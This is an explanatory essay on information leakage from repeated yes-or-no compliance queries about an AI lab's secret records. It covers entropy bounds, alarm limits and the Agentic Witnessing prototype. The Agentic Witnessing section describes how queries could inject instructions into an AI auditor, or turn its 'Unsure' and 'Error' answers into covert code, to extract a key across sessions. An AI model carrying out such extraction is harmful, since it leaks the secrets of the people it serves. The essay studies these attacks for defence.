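# Cumulative leakage from repeated yes-or-no compliance queries on secret research records

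## Who asks, who answers, and what counts as leakage

An agreement to slow or restrict AI research needs a way to check that its members comply. The best evidence is in a lab's internal logs, which also contain the information the lab most wants to keep from its rivals. One proposal is to leave the logs where they are and let the other side ask yes-or-no questions about them. Each answer reveals very little, but an inspector who is allowed to keep asking for years can combine the answers and may learn something the lab would never have agreed to disclose all at once.

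The *prover* is the lab or state whose records are under inspection. The *verifier* asks whether the prover is complying. It may be an independent auditor or a foreign government, and it may want the prover's secrets as well. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, plans for the worst case, in which the verifier is a government working with its own AI companies to steal the prover's models, code and training data. The *evaluator* is an isolated program or AI that reads the records and returns only an answer from a short fixed list. The verifier's questions are *compliance queries*, and an answer that indicates a possible violation is an *alarm*. The *answer history* is the record of all questions so far, with their answers and refusals. *Leakage* is what the verifier can learn about the prover's secrets from that history.

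### A lab with 10,000 records

Suppose a lab has logged 10,000 training runs and agent sessions. An agent session is a stretch of work that an AI system carries out on its own, such as writing and launching an experiment. Each run or session is one *record*. The lab's government has signed an agreement that limits automated capabilities research, meaning the use of AI systems to help make AI systems more capable. Every week, a foreign verifier sends questions about the records.

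*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) offers a recent model for the rule itself. It proposes that AI companies log all their computing work in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), sort it into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, after a third-party auditor has checked them. It also proposes a cap on the capabilities share. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI improving AI, by roughly a year. Under pacing, the capabilities share of their example company's compute falls from 66% to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

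The log behind those percentages reveals far more than the percentages do. For each research job, Dean and Larsen want the log to record the owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets, along with pointers to the agent that started the job and to any jobs and agents the job started in turn. The pointers make a limit on *automated* research checkable because they show which experiments an AI launched. They would also give any outside reader a fairly complete picture of who is working on what. The public report would also describe a random sample of non-capabilities projects, with a suggested sample size of 30. A company might accept this disclosure in its own country, but a state seems very unlikely to accept the same demand from a rival.

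So in the running example the verifier gets a narrower channel. It may ask, "Did capabilities research take more than 15% of the lab's compute last week?" and receive a yes or a no. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare the cap with a rule that a lab may use only models above a certain age for AI research. With a lag of six months, the query becomes "Did any research session last week use a model less than six months old?" The need for records does not depend much on which rule the parties choose. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every such rule requires an account of all the compute, because the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines.

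A yes-or-no answer can also hide a good deal of judgment. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary of capabilities research too fuzzy for a perfect measure, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. That choice is sensible for slowing AI down, but it can weaken secrecy, because a borderline safety project may trigger an alarm and the prover may then have to disclose details of the project to clear itself.

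### The path of one answer

The information moves in five steps.

1. The lab logs each run or session and keeps the full record on its own premises.
2. For each record the lab sends the verifier a *cryptographic commitment*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the record. The fingerprint does not disclose the contents, but it stops matching if the lab later alters them.
3. The verifier sends a compliance query.
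4. The evaluator, which has no open connection to the outside, takes in the records, checks them against the fingerprints and works out the answer.
5. One short answer leaves, and both parties see it.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a scheme of this kind in which the evaluation takes place in a neutral data center that both sides oversee. Cankaya would instead put the evaluation environment inside the prover's own facility. A scheme may allow slightly more answers than yes and no. In Agentic Witnessing, a protocol that Cankaya discusses, an AI auditor reads private files and can return only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error".

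Before it asks its first question, the verifier can already tell that the lab has 10,000 records, because it receives one fingerprint per record. It can also see in which weeks the most fingerprints arrive. The lab can obscure this information by sending fingerprints in batches of fixed size, but it has to plan for that.

### Computation privacy and answer privacy

Most of the engineering effort so far has gone into keeping the records safe while the evaluator works on them. Confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips, shields data during processing. Harack reports a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on private data from more than one organization, but would not bet on today's commercial versions of confidential computing against a determined attempt by the United States or China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled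 Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes add-on devices that would let two parties run a test on a secret model with secret test questions, with each side seeing only the final result. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a similar pilot in August, in which outside partners test a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks in a privacy-preserving environment. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about secret data without showing the data, are also advancing. For example, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes advances in proving that a particular model produced a particular response.

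All of this is *computation privacy*, meaning that nobody outside sees the records while the evaluator computes. *Answer privacy* means that the correct answer, once released, lets the verifier infer little about the records. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) lists the two as separate components, called input privacy and output privacy. OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* compares input privacy to a sealed envelope that the postman carries but cannot read. Output privacy concerns what the person who opens the envelope can work out by reasoning backwards from the letter.

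Perfect computation privacy provides no answer privacy. Suppose the evaluator is flawless, so the verifier learns only the answer to each query. The verifier asks whether the first binary digit of the lab's main training script is a 1, and the evaluator answers truthfully. The next week the verifier asks about the second digit, and so on to the end of the file. The verifier now has the script, although no one has broken any encryption and no record has left the building. The privacy guarantee held every week, but it did not cover the answers. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit. As Cankaya notes, they hide only what the public inputs and the output do not already imply about the secret data.

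No sensible agreement would permit that query, but the queries it would permit differ from it only in degree. "Did any single run use more than 20,000 chips?" is a reasonable question under a rule about large training runs, but the answer also reveals whether the lab's largest run exceeded that number. The parties can reduce this kind of leakage only by changing which questions the verifier may ask, how many it may ask, or how precisely the evaluator answers, not by improving the hardware.

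The computation-privacy designs may make the problem worse by letting the verifier keep its tests secret. Harack points out that this secrecy is sometimes necessary, because a prover who knows the test can train a model to pass it. But a prover who can't read a question can't judge what the answer will reveal.

### What the prover has to lose

The secrets fall roughly into four kinds. *Architecture* is how the lab builds its models, such as the number of layers or the way the network divides work among specialized parts. *Research direction* is what the lab plans to try next and what it has tried and dropped. *Pace* is how fast the research is moving and how much compute the lab devotes to it. *Military use* is whether, where and for what purpose armed forces or intelligence agencies rely on the systems.

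Harack observes that companies worry most about the insights that keep them ahead of competitors, while states worry most about rivals finding weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that security agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover that work anyway. They call the resulting conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that would prove compliance may make a state less safe, or its leaders may believe it would.

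The usual definition of confidentiality in this field is narrower than the list above. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines it as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", from unauthorized access and above all from theft. This definition fits architecture well but fits direction and pace less well, because a rival can learn that a lab has given up one approach for another without obtaining any files.

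The four kinds also differ in size. It takes many yes-or-no answers to reveal a full architecture, but only one to reveal whether a data center does military work. Cankaya warns that even "single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential". The warning is about verifier-controlled devices in the evaluation environment, but it applies just as well to a one-bit secret.

### Bits, priors and entropy

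A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. The *prior probability* of an outcome is how likely the verifier thought it was before the answer came. An outcome with prior probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits when it occurs, so less expected outcomes carry more information.

*Entropy* is the average of this quantity over all the possibilities, and it measures how uncertain the verifier is:

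*H* = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(1/*pᵢ*)

Suppose the verifier wants to know the lab's main research direction and has four candidates. It gives long-term memory a probability of 1/2, synthetic training data 1/4, a new architecture 1/8, and teams of cooperating agents 1/8. The entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits.

If the verifier asks "Is it long-term memory?", a yes leaves no entropy. A no leaves three candidates with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is 1.5 bits. The two replies are equally likely, so on average 0.75 bits of uncertainty remain, and the answer has leaked exactly one bit. Asking "Is it teams of agents?" leaks only about 0.54 bits on average, because the reply will probably be no, as the verifier expected. But in the one case in eight where the reply is yes, the verifier gains 3 bits at once and knows the direction, so a low average doesn't mean that every possible answer is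 harmless.

Weekly compliance queries usually have one answer that is much more likely than the other. If the verifier is 99% sure that the lab is under its cap, an all-clear carries about 0.015 bits and an alarm about 6.6, for an average of 0.08 bits per query. These numbers measure information about compliance, which the agreement entitles the verifier to have. Leakage is only the reduction in the verifier's uncertainty about the secrets. An answer about the cap may leak close to nothing about architecture but considerably more about pace.

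### What the verifier already knows

The arithmetic above depends on the verifier's priors, which the prover has to guess and which are unlikely to be vague. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A verifier with a list like that only has to find out which of the known techniques the lab uses, rather than discover them through its questions. Job advertisements and the moves of well-known researchers can further narrow down the lab's research direction.

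Compute budgets are also partly public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how the company allocates compute and how much of its AI research is done by AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* offers outside estimates of the compute that five leading developers use. These estimates count the capacity each developer uses, which can differ greatly from what it owns (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

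Electricity is a further source, if the verifier can get a sensor close enough. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU and fitted a statistical model only to permitted work, which was idling and inference (running a finished model). The resulting monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training that the operator disguised in five different ways. When the operator interleaved training with ordinary inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. The method relies on an honest recording of the permitted work. An operator can defeat the monitor, without setting off any alarm, by slipping training into that recording.

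*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) is more cautious about what a meter can establish. The operator controls the machines' clocks, number formats and idle states, and a power reading alone cannot confirm that the declared computation took place. Even at best, power readings help establish mainly whether the lab is training and how much. Someone who already had them would learn little from the answer to "Did the lab train a model on Tuesday night?" but almost as much as before from the answer to a query about what the model was for.

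Outside knowledge can also let a verifier learn more from an answer. Suppose that public estimates put the lab's total compute at the equivalent of one million chips. If the evaluator answers no when asked whether capabilities research reached 15% of that total, the verifier can calculate that fewer than 150,000 chips' worth of compute went into building better models. Without the estimate, the verifier would learn only that the share was under 15%.

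## How much a fixed number of answers can reveal

The calculations so far depended on the verifier's prior beliefs, which the prover can only guess. A cruder calculation, which needs no priors, counts the different answer histories the verifier could end up with. That number limits the leakage whatever the questions are about.

### Counting the histories

Suppose the evaluator picks each answer from a list of *A* possibilities. After one question there are *A* possible histories, after two there are *A* × *A*, and after *k* there are *Aᵏ*. A quantity with *N* possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ *N* bits, and a history cannot carry more information about the secrets than its own entropy. If *S* is the secret and *Y* is the answer history,

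*I*(*S*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*S*) ≤ *H*(*Y*) ≤ *k* log₂ *A*

The left-hand side is the *mutual information*, the average amount by which the history reduces the verifier's uncertainty about the secret. Answering one yes-or-no question a week can therefore leak at most 52 bits a year.

It may seem that a clever verifier could beat this cap by choosing each question in the light of earlier answers. It can't. Picture the whole exchange as a tree in which each question is a fork with *A* branches. The verifier's strategy decides which question stands at each fork, but it doesn't add branches, so after *k* questions the tree still has at most *Aᵏ* ends. The questions themselves carry no extra information about the records, because the strategy and the earlier answers determine them. (If the verifier picks some questions at random, the argument holds separately for each outcome of the random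 draw.)

Adapting the questions helps the verifier get closer to the cap. Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues modeled adversaries who choose each step after seeing the last result, and found that adapting increases information flow.

*A* has to count every reply the verifier can tell apart. If the evaluator may also refuse to answer, each reply has three possible values and the yearly cap rises from 52 bits to about 82. If the verifier can also tell a quick reply from a slow one, *A* doubles to six. An evaluator can prevent this timing leak by always taking the same time to respond.

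### The chance of guessing a secret

A year of questions can leak 52 bits, but a prover may also want to know how likely the verifier is to guess the secret. Let *V* be the verifier's chance of guessing it in one try before any answers arrive, which is the probability of the most likely candidate. After each possible history of answers, the verifier names the candidate that now looks best. The probability that a given history occurs and the named candidate is right can't exceed that candidate's original probability, which is at most *V*. Adding this up over *N* possible histories gives at most *N* × *V*. Each yes-or-no answer can therefore at most double the chance of a correct guess, and *k* answers can multiply it by at most 2*ᵏ*.

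The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed measuring leakage by this growth in the chance of a correct guess, and the slides of Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce the argument. *Min-entropy leakage* is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the chance grows. In the earlier example of four research directions, the most likely one, long-term memory, has a probability of 1/2. After asking "Is it long-term memory?", the verifier guesses right three times in four, because it is always right after a yes and right half the time after a no. The factor is 1.5, so the min-entropy leakage is about 0.58 bits, although the same answer carries one bit of mutual information.

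Smith wanted a new measure because mutual information can badly understate a threat. Two programs that read a random 256-bit key illustrate the problem. An all-or-nothing program prints the whole key if its last three binary digits are zeros, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise prints the number 1. A partial program always prints the last 33 digits, leaving 223 to guess. The mutual information is about 32.2 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 33 for the partial one, so the partial program looks slightly worse, even though only the all-or-nothing program ever reveals the whole key. Min-entropy leakage ranks them more sensibly, at about 253 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 33 for the partial one. As *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out, mutual information suits engineers who will use a channel many times, but an adversary may see only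 one output or a few.

*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) notes that this ranking depends on the key being uniformly random. A verifier who already knew that the key did not end in three zeros would learn nothing from the all-or-nothing program and a great deal from the partial one. The prover therefore still has to consider priors when using either measure.

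However, if the evaluator is exact, neither kind of leakage can exceed the logarithm of the number of distinguishable histories. Min-entropy leakage reaches this cap when every value of the secret is equally likely. *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage* (Smith, 2012) also gives bounds for repeated runs and for adaptive sequences in terms of the leakage of each step.

The cap also covers secrets that the records reveal only indirectly, such as what the lab will try next year. The guessing argument holds even if the secret isn't written in the records, as long as the answers depend on the secret only through them.

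### Predictable answers and a limit on alarms

Most compliance answers are predictable, and predictable answers leak less. An answer that is 99% predictable carries about 0.08 bits, so 1,000 such answers carry at most about 81 bits rather than 1,000. This limit depends on the answers being that predictable to the verifier. A verifier who is after secrets will look for questions where yes and no seem equally likely, and the prover can't identify those questions because it can't inspect the verifier's beliefs.

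The prover can count alarms, though. Suppose the agreement allows 1,000 questions and the evaluator stops answering after the second alarm. The whole history is then determined by which questions, if any, set off alarms. There is one possible history with no alarm, 1,000 with one, and 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 with two. That makes 500,501 histories, so the answers can reveal at most about 19 bits.

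| Questions allowed | Alarms before the evaluator stops | Possible histories | Cap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no limit | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 2.7 × 10²³ | 78 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 500,501 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 50,005,001 | 26 |

Each permitted alarm can increase the leakage by up to about ten bits, while extra questions add little. Asking ten times as many questions, with the same two alarms, adds fewer than seven bits. A verifier that only wants to check compliance can therefore ask often, as long as it expects the answers to be reassuring.

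The counting argument comes from research on statistics. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) wanted to let analysts reuse a *holdout set*, the data they set aside to check whether a pattern found in the rest is real. An analyst who checks one hypothesis after another against the same holdout set gradually learns its quirks and starts to find patterns that exist nowhere else. The analyst means no harm but is in much the same position as the verifier, since each check reveals a little about data the analyst can't see.

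Their basic theorem bounds the chance of a bad outcome, such as accepting a false pattern. If that chance is at most β for every answer history fixed in advance, then it is at most β times the number of possible histories when the history depends on the hidden data. When the bad outcome is a correct guess by the verifier, this is the same guessing bound, though the theorem comes from a different field.

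Dwork and colleagues then built an algorithm, SparseValidate, based on the observation that most checks come out as expected. The analyst may submit any yes-or-no test, including one that depends on earlier results, and the algorithm returns the true answer. It limits both the total number of questions, *m*, and the number of positive answers, *B*, and stops when either limit is reached. They prove their bound by counting the possible strings of answers with at most *B* positives, of which there are no more than *mᴮ*. For 1,000 questions and two positives, this rougher formula gives a million strings, or about 20 bits. A related method, the sparse vector technique, also adds noise to the answers.

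They also explain why a small average isn't enough. With only 32 bits of mutual information, the probability of an event such as guessing a 256-bit key can rise from 2⁻²⁵⁶ to as high as 1 in 16. If the count of histories is capped at 32 bits instead, the probability stays below 2⁻²²⁴. So the 19 bits in the example are a much stronger guarantee than the 81, and not only because 19 is the smaller number.

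The alarm limit creates a problem in arms control, because two alarms may mean two real violations, and a lab that has committed two should not escape further scrutiny. The second alarm would therefore have to trigger another procedure, perhaps an inspection, and anything the inspectors see would be revealed in addition to the 19 bits.

### Agentic Witnessing

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, April 2026) applied the simple *k* log₂ *A* cap to a working prototype. Rowstron, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, designed the system for any private collection of files and tested it on computer code.

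Three AI agents take part. The Prover holds the files and provides operations to list, read and search them. The Auditor, which acts as the evaluator, is built on a large language model and is designed to run inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a processor that lets outsiders verify which program it contains. The Verifier never sees the files. It breaks a broad question, such as whether some code does what a research paper describes, into small ones, choosing each after reading the previous answer.

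A session begins when the prover signs a ticket stating how many questions the verifier may ask (Rowstron suggests about 40) and how many file operations the Auditor may use per question (for example, 50). The prover also supplies a fingerprint of every file, so that it can't swap files during the session. For each question, the Auditor searches the files, reasons about what it finds, and returns "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". A hard-coded filter blocks any other output, in case the verifier's questions contain instructions that trick the Auditor into revealing more. The Auditor logs its reasoning and encrypts the log so that only the prover can read it.

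Each answer is one of four options, so it carries at most two bits, and 40 questions leak at most 80 bits. Rowstron concludes that a verifier can't use the channel to reconstruct model weights or a 256-bit key. The bound covers only what reaches the verifier. In the prototype, the Auditor used a commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, over the internet, so the model's provider also received parts of the files. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and expects providers to offer sealed versions of their best models. The prototype also emulated the sealed hardware.

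To test whether such terse answers are useful, Rowstron took 21 computer-science papers with public code and treated the code as secret. The Verifier agent had to answer five broad questions about each paper: whether the code implemented the paper, whether there was good evidence that the published results came from the code, whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 small questions.

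Of the 42 answers on whether a paper matched its code, 37 were yes, as expected. Rowstron checked the other five and judged them correct. One repository, for example, lacked the main components of the system described in its paper. As a control, Rowstron then gave the Verifier agent a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase, and all 42 answers were no.

The answers to questions about the code alone were less reliable, and 18 of the 63 changed between the two runs even though the code was the same. A coding agent with full access to the papers and code agreed with every answer about the match and disputed 11 of the others. Rowstron found that the changed answers were mostly borderline cases, which is plausible, but compliance with a research cap will also involve plenty of borderline cases. Mistakes would also use up an alarm limit. If the evaluator raised a false alarm on 1% of questions,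 a perfectly compliant lab would reach a limit of two alarms after about 200 questions.

Setting a limit on the number of questions is also difficult. Seven of the 21 audits used more than 40 questions, so a limit of 40 per audit would have cut them short. The longest used 54 questions and had a cap of 108 bits. A prover who wants a tight cap and a verifier who wants a thorough audit will disagree about how many questions to allow, and the test gives a rough idea of where that disagreement starts.

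Rowstron also used the system to audit its own paper and code. An early draft of the paper described limits on questions and file operations that were missing from the code. The system reported that the code only partly implemented the paper and listed the query budget among the missing features, so the code did not yet enforce the 80-bit bound. A later audit found the budget in place.

That later audit also included a question about whether anyone had tried to extract information from the codebase through the system. The verdict was that someone had, but the attempt was of low quality, using a basic script with none of the standard attack tools and no analysis of the results. The arithmetic behind the 80-bit figure is sound if the filter and the counter work, but there is still very little experience of people trying to get around them.

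### A key in seven sessions

The 80-bit cap applies to one session. The prover signs a new ticket for each session, and the Auditor keeps no memory between sessions. Rowstron had a good reason for this design, since an attack on the Auditor in one session can't affect the next. But without memory, the Auditor also can't detect when a new session's questions continue those from the last one.

Rowstron describes how the digit-by-digit attack that would copy out a training script could also extract a secret key. A 256-bit key takes 256 exact yes-or-no answers. At 40 answers per session, which is within the limit, six sessions would reveal 240 bits and leave 65,536 candidates, few enough for a computer to try them all. A seventh session would reveal the remaining 16 bits. If the verifier could also get the Auditor to use "Unsure" and "Error" as code for further values, four sessions would be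 enough to reveal the whole key.

If the parties instead counted every session against a single limit of 40 yes-or-no answers, the verifier's chance of guessing the key would never rise above 2⁻²¹⁶. Someone other than the Auditor would have to keep the count. The prover is the obvious choice because it issues the tickets and already logs every exchange, though the verifier would presumably want its own copy. Deciding how large the limit should be over years of inspection is harder.

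An alarm limit would stop this attack much sooner if every yes counted as an alarm. About half the digits of a random key are ones, so the second yes would come after four questions on average. The verifier could ask questions less likely to get a yes, but each answer would then reveal less, and even 1,000 questions would reveal no more than 19 bits.

### What a bit is worth

A cap of 40 bits is a worst case. A verifier learns that much from 40 yes-or-no answers only if each answer is equally likely to be yes or no given all the earlier ones, and depends on the secret alone. Honest questions about last week's compute share will leak far less. A prover who treats the cap as a forecast may refuse inspections that would have revealed very little.

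The cap can also make the prover feel too safe, because the one bit that reveals military work counts the same as a bit from an obsolete configuration file. Dwork and colleagues similarly point out that a very short output can still violate differential privacy, since its few bits may all be about one person in the dataset.

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced a measure that takes value into account, called *g-leakage*. It starts from a *gain function*, *g*(*w*, *x*), which states how much the adversary gains from acting on the guess *w* when the secret is really *x*. In a common version the values run from 0 to 1. Before any answers, the adversary picks the guess with the highest expected gain:

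*V_g* = max over *w* of Σₓ *p*(*x*) *g*(*w*, *x*)

After seeing the answers, the attacker updates its probabilities and again chooses the guess with the highest expected gain. Averaging that gain over the possible answer histories gives a new expected gain. The g-leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new expected gain to the old one. If the gain is 1 for naming the secret exactly and 0 otherwise, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions can reward a guess that is close or partly correct.

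Suppose a data center has a 50% chance of doing military work, and its training runs use one of 1,024 equally likely values for some minor setting. The verifier may ask either "Does it do military work?" or "Is the setting in the upper half of the list?" If the verifier gains only by guessing both facts correctly, either answer raises its chance of doing so from 1/2,048 to 1/1,024, so either leaks one bit. If it instead gains 1 for guessing correctly about the military work and nothing for the setting, its expected gain starts at 1/2. The answer about military work raises that to 1, while the answer about the setting leaves it at 1/2, a g-leakage of zero.

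By the same reasoning, the counting cap still holds under any such gain function, so *N* possible histories can multiply the expected gain by at most *N*, as long as no gain is negative. But in the example, doubling the expected gain brings it to its maximum, so even a one-bit cap offers no protection. A cap on the number of answers can protect a large secret such as a key or model weights, but to protect a one-bit secret, the parties have to rule out the questions that bear on it or make the answers less exact.

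Someone also has to choose the gain function. The prover knows best which of its secrets matter, but a gain function that put a high value on one technique would show the verifier where to look. The two sides could instead agree on values for broad categories, such as architecture or military use. This would reveal less, but the values would not account for whatever is unusual about the lab.

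## How few questions identify an architecture or a research direction

A careless verifier may learn far less than a cap on leakage allows, but a skilled one can often learn nearly that much. Its questions can look much like ordinary compliance checks.

### Halving the candidates

The verifier starts with a list of candidates for the secret and a probability for each. It asks a question that splits the list into two groups of roughly equal probability, drops the group that the answer rules out, and splits the rest again. With *N* equally likely candidates it needs log₂ *N* questions, rounded up.

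Benchmarks from automated architecture search catalogue possible neural networks, mostly small ones for recognizing images. NAS-Bench-201 contains 15,625 designs, so 14 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one of them (2¹⁴ is 16,384). NAS-Bench-101 contains 423,624 designs and needs 19 questions. The search space behind NAS-Bench-301 has about 10¹⁸ designs, about 64 trillion times as many as NAS-Bench-201, and needs 60 questions.

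When some candidates are more likely than others, the best plan comes from Huffman coding, a method of data compression. The verifier joins the two least likely candidates into one group, adds their probabilities, and repeats this on the new list until one group remains. It then works backward from the last join, asking at each step which of the two joined groups contains the secret. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) states the standard result that, for a secret with entropy *H*, this plan needs fewer than *H* + 1 questions on average. No plan can average fewer than *H*, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average.

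The four research directions in the earlier example have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The verifier asks about long-term memory, then synthetic data, then a new architecture, and stops when only one candidate is left. It needs one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise. The average is 1.75, which equals the entropy *H*. A cautious verifier might want to finish with a yes that confirms the secret, which raises the average to 1.875 here. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) proves that the average stays between *H* and *H* + 1 even with that requirement.

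### Ten design choices

A verifier trying to infer a lab's architecture can use published models to estimate the probability of each design choice. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes 93 language models from 2026, nearly all with downloadable weights. The table below shows how many of them made each choice.

A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, while a *dense* model uses all its parameters every time. *Attention* is how a model refers back to earlier text. Grouped-query attention saves memory by sharing stored data between parallel parts of the attention mechanism, and latent attention saves it by compressing the data. Layers also differ in how much earlier text they can reach. A full layer covers all of it, a window layer covers the most recent part, and a sparse layer covers a selection.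 A recurrent layer keeps a running summary of fixed size, and a convolution layer combines only a few neighboring words.

| Design choice | Options, with number of models | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | mixture of experts 71; dense 22 | 0.79 |
| Total parameters | under 100 billion 41; 100 to under 500 billion 24; 500 billion to under 1 trillion 15; 1 trillion or more 13 | 1.85 |
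| Attention type | grouped-query 64; latent 28; other 1 | 0.96 |
| Memory mechanism | some window layers 30; some recurrent layers 24; full layers only 19; sparse layers 16; convolution layers 4 | 2.13 |
| Window or recurrent layers per long-range layer | about three or fewer 29; more 25 | 0.58 |
| Number of experts | up to 128: 10; 129 to 256: 15; 257 to 384: 10; more: 8 | 1.50 |
| Experts in use at a time | fewer than eight 11; eight 25; more 7 | 1.06 |
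| Runs some layers more than once | no 89; yes 4 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuning method | four equally likely options (assumed) | 2.00 |
| Optimizer | two equally likely options (assumed) | 1.00 |
| **Total** | | **12.1** |

Some models combine several memory mechanisms. The table lists a model as recurrent if it has any recurrent layers, and otherwise under the first of convolution, sparse or window layers that it has. Three of the choices arise only for some models, because a dense model has no experts to count. The table therefore multiplies their entropy by the chance that they arise. Each expert figure comes from the 43 cards that state it. The last two rows are guesses because, as Raschka's *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* explains, the gallery's diagrams leave out many training details.

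If the ten choices were independent, the best plan would find the whole combination in 12.1 to 13.1 questions on average, though it might include strange questions, such as whether the design belongs to an arbitrary list of several thousand combinations. The verifier can do almost as well by settling one choice at a time, with questions like "Does the model have more than 256 experts?" This takes about 13.6 questions on average and never more than 17. Rowstron's suggested limit of about 40 questions per session would allow almost three such searches.

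The total of 12.1 bits is probably too high, because the choices are not independent. All 52 models in the gallery with at least 100 billion parameters use a mixture of experts, so a verifier who knows that the lab's model is large can skip asking whether it uses one. Of those 52 models, 26 use grouped-query attention and 26 use latent attention, so the question about attention becomes worth a full bit.

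Several of the 93 cards describe the same backbone after further training, so the sample contains fewer than 93 independent decisions. The proportions still look fairly stable, at least for attention. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, which covers 138 models including older ones, counts 96 with grouped-query attention or a close relative and 36 with latent attention.

Other proportions change faster. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 58 published architectures and found that the share combining different attention or memory mechanisms rose from 9 of 25 in 2024 and 2025 to 17 of 27 in 2026. A verifier that still relied on the older share would lose only about 0.2 bits on this choice, but it would lose more if its list of options were out of date. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language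 Models* (2026) lists Mixtral, from 2024, with 8 experts, of which 2 work at a time, and Kimi K2, from 2025, with 384 experts, of which 8 work at a time. All 43 cards from 2026 that give a number list at least 32 experts. A developer's previous model isn't always a good guide either. Tan and colleagues describe how the Chinese company MiniMax went from a recurrent hybrid to full attention and then to a mixture of full and sparse layers.

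The greatest weakness of such a list is that it contains only published ideas. A lab's most valuable secret may be a technique that nobody else has, in which case nothing on the list will match. Compliance checks can help the verifier judge whether this is likely. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research. One is an AI evaluator that reads a lab's code, logs and documents and reports only findings relevant to compliance, such as code that implements a new training algorithm. If the evaluator reports nothing of the kind, the verifier learns that the lab probably trains with known methods, which makes a list of published methods more useful for the rest of the search.

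A successful search yields only a rough description. Twelve bits can distinguish a trillion-parameter mixture of experts with recurrent layers from its alternatives, but they don't include the exact dimensions, the data or the weights. The rough description may still be most of what a rival wants when deciding where to put its own research effort.

### Thresholds that move

"Did the largest run use more than *X* operations?" is an ordinary compliance query. If the agreement fixes *X*, the answer reveals only whether the run exceeded that limit. But a verifier that can choose a new *X* for each query can repeat the question to measure how many operations the run used.

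Suppose the run used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the verifier knows only that the number lies between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. Each question halves the remaining range of exponents by asking whether the run used more than the number of operations at its midpoint. The answer is yes at 10^25.5 (about 3.2 × 10²⁵), yes at 10^26.25 (about 1.8 × 10²⁶) and no at 10^26.625 (about 4.2 × 10²⁶). After five questions the verifier has narrowed the number to between 1.78 and 2.21 × 10²⁶, and after ten to between 1.994 and 2.008 × 10²⁶, a range whose ends are 0.7% apart.

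A limit of two alarms slows this search if every yes counts as an alarm. The verifier has to start near the top of the range, where a no is likely, and work downward in large steps until it sets off the first alarm. It then searches that last interval in small steps, again from the top, until it sets off the second. Ten questions can distinguish only 56 ranges instead of 1,024, which locates the run to within about 13%. The verifier needs 45 questions to match the precision that ten gave before.

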